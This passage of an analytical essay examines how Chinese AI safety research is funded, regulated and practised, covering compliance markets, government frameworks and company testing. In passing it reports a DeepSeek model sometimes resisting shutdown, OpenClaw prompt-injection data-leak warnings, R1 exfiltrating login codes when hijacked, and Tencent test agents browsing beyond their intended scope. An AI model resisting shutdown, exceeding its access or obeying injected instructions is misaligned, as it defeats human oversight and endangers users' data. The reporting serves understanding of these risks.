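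The response to OpenClaw is a better test of the rules explanation because it involved several kinds of group at once. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly through China in early 2026, and state agencies warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak users' data. AI Safety in China lists some of the technical work on the problem. Tsinghua and Ant Group published a five-layer security framework, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute published an audit tool. Researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, disclosed and patched a flaw with colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities. Only the first project has a named company partner, but all three aimed to protect a product already in use. Public alarm can evidently set the topic without a company's help, although quick responses to one event are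 weak evidence of what these groups usually study.

### Who pays for safety research

In an October 2026 article, ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money holds back Chinese AI safety more than a lack of concern does. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, while those in the United States received $557 billion, roughly 27 times as much. Of the Chinese total, 37% went to health, 25% to education and around 10%, or about $2.1 billion, to scientific research.

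The article puts Western donations to AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year and predicts well over $1 billion by 2027, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. Both figures are the author's own estimates, and the wide range shows how rough they are. Even so, about 12% of what Chinese donors give to science would match the lower end. The total amount of Chinese giving is therefore not the main obstacle, since donors have the money but spend it on other causes.

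Two laws from 2016 help explain their choices. The Charity Law makes charities register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, which favours causes that officials already approve of. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities supervise them. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting the same share from within China in a few years. An American foundation that wanted to fund an independent alignment group in Beijing would need a structure that the government accepts.

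The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, gives Chinese experts a platform but few new research posts. It started in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, and its members' staff already had jobs at places such as Tsinghua. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and does not seem set up to test frontier models.

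Poor funding better explains why few people work on AI safety than why those who do choose guardrails, since a theoretical paper on deception can cost less than training a filter on a million examples. The shortage does affect the choice of topic, because the remaining funders are companies and the state. The state pays for some work on distant risks, including the Beijing laboratory for superalignment, but ChinaTalk argues that independent groups are better at developing ideas before governments think they matter. In the West, small nonprofits could study loss of control for years while most officials regarded it as science fiction. A Chinese researcher with the same interest in 2019 would first have needed a university or a ministry to take it seriously.

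### The market for compliance and testing

Companies that cannot manage a filing alone can buy help on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. ChinaTalk's reporter contacted sellers there while posing as a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for a full filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days, though the customer would still have to improve the model. That seller estimated four months for the official review and promised a refund if the application failed.

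Sellers at this cheap end of the market provide paperwork, so they have little use for a university group. The paperwork may pay for itself, because many local governments give rewards or cheap computing power only to companies that have filed. Some of these schemes offer hundreds of thousands of yuan or even millions, though often only to first-time applicants, large models or competition winners.

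RealAI and BotSmart sell more demanding services, as do Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase. BotSmart helps customers with filing, tests models for "ideological alignment", and uses its own model to judge other models' output. This work is closer to research, and a university group that studies how reliably one model can grade another could contribute to it. The same question matters for longer-horizon alignment, but a customer who wants a filing needs an answer only for current models and the topics that are forbidden now.

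BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024, would pass 113 billion in 2025 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing 22.3% a year. These figures are inconsistent, because growing from 89 billion to 242 billion in four years requires about 28% a year. At 22.3%, the market would reach only 199 billion by 2028.

The starting figure also looks far too large for the services described here. If 6,000 filings had each cost 80,000 yuan, the top price on Taobao, the total would be 480 million yuan, or about half a percent of BotSmart's figure for 2024. Large companies spend more than 80,000 yuan per filing, but the forecast probably also includes a lot of ordinary computer security, since the Chinese word for safety can mean security too.

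ChinaTalk doubts the forecast for other reasons. The forecast assumes that regulation will keep expanding, and many small companies lower their costs by building on open models that have already passed review. BotSmart also profits if investors believe in a large market. There is still some reason to expect growth in more serious testing. A list of forbidden words is of little use against an agent that makes payments or runs other software, and a company that faces punishment for what its agents do would want testers who try hard to make them misbehave.

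### Official interest in loss of control

Some of that wider demand appeared on 14 September 2026, when China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards body TC260 prepared it under the internet regulator's supervision. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, the framework covers models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers or hide their capabilities. These are central topics in longer-horizon alignment.

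However, SemiAnalysis found that the framework does not impose compulsory duties based on how capable a model is, The Indian Express reported. A company can still launch its chatbot if it ignores loss of control, but it breaks the rules if it skips a required filing. Until that changes, a manager with money for only one project has a strong reason to choose the filter.

CAICT's plans for safety testing go further than the tests it has run. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for Chinese models. Its first results of the year covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely wrote harmful text, but many still had trouble refusing malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, so it could be some time before models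 are tested for deception.

Companies can register for CAICT's tests and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". A developer could lose customers over a poor rating, but CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, which weakens the incentive to avoid one.

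Official interest may also stay limited because many people in China think the danger is distant. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese developers do not expect AI to start improving itself rapidly any time soon, partly because they have too little computing power. Policymakers seem to agree and worry more about political unrest, dependence on chatbots and harm to children. Chan sees cyberattacks as one of two larger threats that have begun to receive special attention in Beijing. This attention would explain why several Chinese developers acted on hacking first.

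### What companies did in 2026

Moonshot limited the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model in October, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent followed on 4 November with Hy4. It excluded material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the model's training data, but kept material on finding and repairing flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in the same article that Tencent's own specialists found no sign of higher cyberattack risk and no meaningful help with harmful biology. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

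The filtering protects people from misuse of the product, so it is closer to a guardrail than to longer-horizon alignment. Anyone with the weights could still try to teach the model the missing skills, and it may pick up some of them from ordinary programming. Zhipu's surprise at GLM-5.3's hacking ability is consistent with that possibility. The filtering also makes the model less useful to security teams, who test their own systems with the same methods that criminals use.

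In October Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter control over its agents' internet access. Such an incident gives a company a practical reason to pay for research on supervising agents, whatever the regulator demands.

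DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model for loss-of-control risks and agreed not to alter or block the results, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, a Spanish-language account of reporting by the South China Morning Post. Concordia found that V4 Pro had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, but sometimes resisted attempts to switch it off. The August version was substantially safer than the April one.

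Tencent worked on Hy4's risks with the Israeli-American start-up Alice and with Fangcun AI, the Beijing company that had tested DeepSeek for shutdown resistance. Fangcun's chief executive is Li Xiaojian and its chief scientist is Dong Yinpeng, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Both names appear on the Tsinghua study that tried to predict loss of control. Fangcun is trying to turn much the same research into a business, with Tencent as a partner and its tests of DeepSeek's models as a public demonstration.

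Dong told Global Times that training alone cannot make AI safe and that models also need outside monitoring while they run. He argued that if AI systems start developing their successors, people may have to supervise that process too. Fangcun treats these problems as subjects for both research and future products, so it has less need to choose between studying future systems and developing something to sell. The company would gain customers if others accepted Dong's argument, but the argument is reasonable because a model can pass every test before launch and still break a rule on a long task.

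ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is weaker evidence of change than its name suggests. TechNode reports that the department ranks at the same level as ByteDance's model team and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The department grew out of a data team, and its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Better data can make a model safer, but none of the reported work involves deception or control.

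### How little companies publish

SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases had published safety results, which seems to contradict these signs of interest. The sample explains part of the difference, because it consists of 741 product models and 116 research models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, before Hy4 existed.

The researchers searched each release's model card, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a result only if it gave a number or a substantial conclusion about a named model, for instance on harmful answers, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A statement that the company had tested the model did not count. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases and a specific result for 31. The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures too vague to count.

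The researchers also did not apply one model's result to related models. If a developer released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, they would count one release in eight as having published results. The share of flagship models with published results could therefore be much higher than 3.6%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies because they name and count their versions differently, which also rules out a simple comparison between Zhipu, with its university origins, and the rest. There was no equivalent count for American developers either.

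SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, a finding that does not depend on the counting method. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro covers all three risks and looks like an exception. Tencent's promised report could be another.

Rules also discourage publication. Colville notes that Chinese companies must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. Zhipu took down its public list of software flaws its model had found and said future findings would go through state databases. Such rules apply to every developer, so a lack of published results is poor evidence that university ties have narrowed a company's interests.

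### What DeepSeek suggests

DeepSeek did not grow out of a university safety group, so it offers a rough idea of how a Chinese developer behaves without one. It did not start out stronger on safety. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* describes tests by the American government's CAISI in 2025. When testers used publicly known tricks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. When testers tried to hijack an agent, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

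DeepSeek had clearly trained its models to control political content. Jackson mentions an American report that DeepSeek suppressed more than 85% of responses on human rights, democracy, Taiwan or Hong Kong. When CAISI ran the models from their weights, without DeepSeek's online filters, DeepSeek's V3.1 still repeated misleading official narratives in 12% of its Chinese-language answers, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. The filing rules would encourage this combination of strong political control and weak resistance to misuse, so university influence isn't needed to explain it.

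By late 2026 it was buying tests of loss of control. So was Zhipu, which had used NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities and worked with Concordia in September. The two companies have different origins but ended up doing similar things, and they face similar financial pressure. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more. Wherever its founders used to work, a company in that position will find it hard to delay a launch for research.

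According to Cognitive Revolution, most of the safety gap between American and Chinese developers comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other American developers look much more like the Chinese ones. If so, there is also less need for an explanation specific to Chinese universities.

But we can't tell from DeepSeek's conduct how a tie to a company affects a professor. Zhipu might treat safety exactly as DeepSeek does and still take up the time of Tsinghua students who would otherwise study oversight. DeepSeek has also benefited from other companies' partnerships with universities, so a developer can leave guardrail work to academics without having a university partner of its own. Huawei and Zhejiang University built a safer version of R1, and Tsinghua and RealAI built others. None of them needed DeepSeek's help, because the weights were public.

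### More research or narrower research

Whether company money adds to safety research or narrows it depends mostly on what is in short supply. ChinaTalk's author met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but expected to need another job. If the field has enough willing researchers and lacks only the money to employ them, a company that hires three of them to build a filter has probably not deprived the field of three alignment papers, since they might otherwise have worked on advertising software.

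Experienced supervisors are harder to find than students. Suppose a professor has time for eight students, and state grants pay for five who study deception. A company that funds three more to work on filters displaces nobody. If it funds five, two of the students who study deception have to change topic or leave. Giving the professor a post at the company could have the same effect for less money. If the post left the professor time for only six students, three students on filters would leave room for only three of the original five.

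The narrowing can also last after the money runs out. According to ChinaTalk, much of what counts as safety in China is closer to ideological compliance than to deeper research. A graduate who spends three years training a model to avoid forbidden subjects learns useful skills in data and training, but may find it easier to get the next grant for a better filter than for a first paper on deception. But someone without a funded post would not learn those skills, and Dong's move from refusal training to work on loss of control shows that a researcher can change direction.

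Contracts could settle part of the disagreement. DeepSeek paid Concordia and gave up the right to change or block Concordia's findings, so a customer can fund a test without controlling the result. A joint laboratory could adopt the same rule for its papers and reserve a share of its budget for topics the university alone chooses. But its researchers would know that the company still decides whether to renew the agreement after three years.
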